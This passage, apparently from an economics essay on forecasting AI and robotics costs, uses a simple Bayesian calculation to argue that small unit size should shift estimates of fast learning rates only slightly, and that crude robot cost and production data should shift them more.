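Small unit size should move a forecast only a little, as a simple Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI costs are equally likely to behave like those of computing, with fast learning, or like those of physical plant, with slow learning. Suppose also that fast and slow learners are the upper and lower halves of all technologies. Given the correlation of 0.47 found by Sweerts and colleagues, about 66% of fast learners would have smaller-than-typical units, compared with 34% of slow learners. Knowing that a technology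 has small units therefore multiplies the odds of fast learning by 0.66/0.34, or 1.9, which raises the probability from 50% to 66%.

That would be a meaningful change if AI clearly had small units and the correlation clearly applied to it. Suppose the forecaster is 60% confident that the chip is the right unit and gives a 40% chance to the data centre, for which the evidence points the other way. The probability of fast learning becomes

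0.6 × 66% + 0.4 × 34% = 53%

If a correlation from energy technologies also has only a 50% chance of holding for AI, the probability falls to about 52%. At the midpoints of Davidson and Hadshar's ranges (37% for hardware industries and 18% for energy), the expected learning rate rises from 27.5% to just under 28%.

Even crude cost data should change a forecast more than unit size does. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% in a year, and Denain and Rivière report that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. Together, these figures imply a learning rate of about 22%. The cost and production figures are both shaky, and they may cover different robots or different years. But if the learning rate estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and Davidson and Hadshar's ranges each cover 95% of their sector, the probability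 that robots belong with the fast-learning hardware industries falls from 50% to 28%. Unit size alone would have raised it to 58%, assuming the same 50% chance that the correlation applies.
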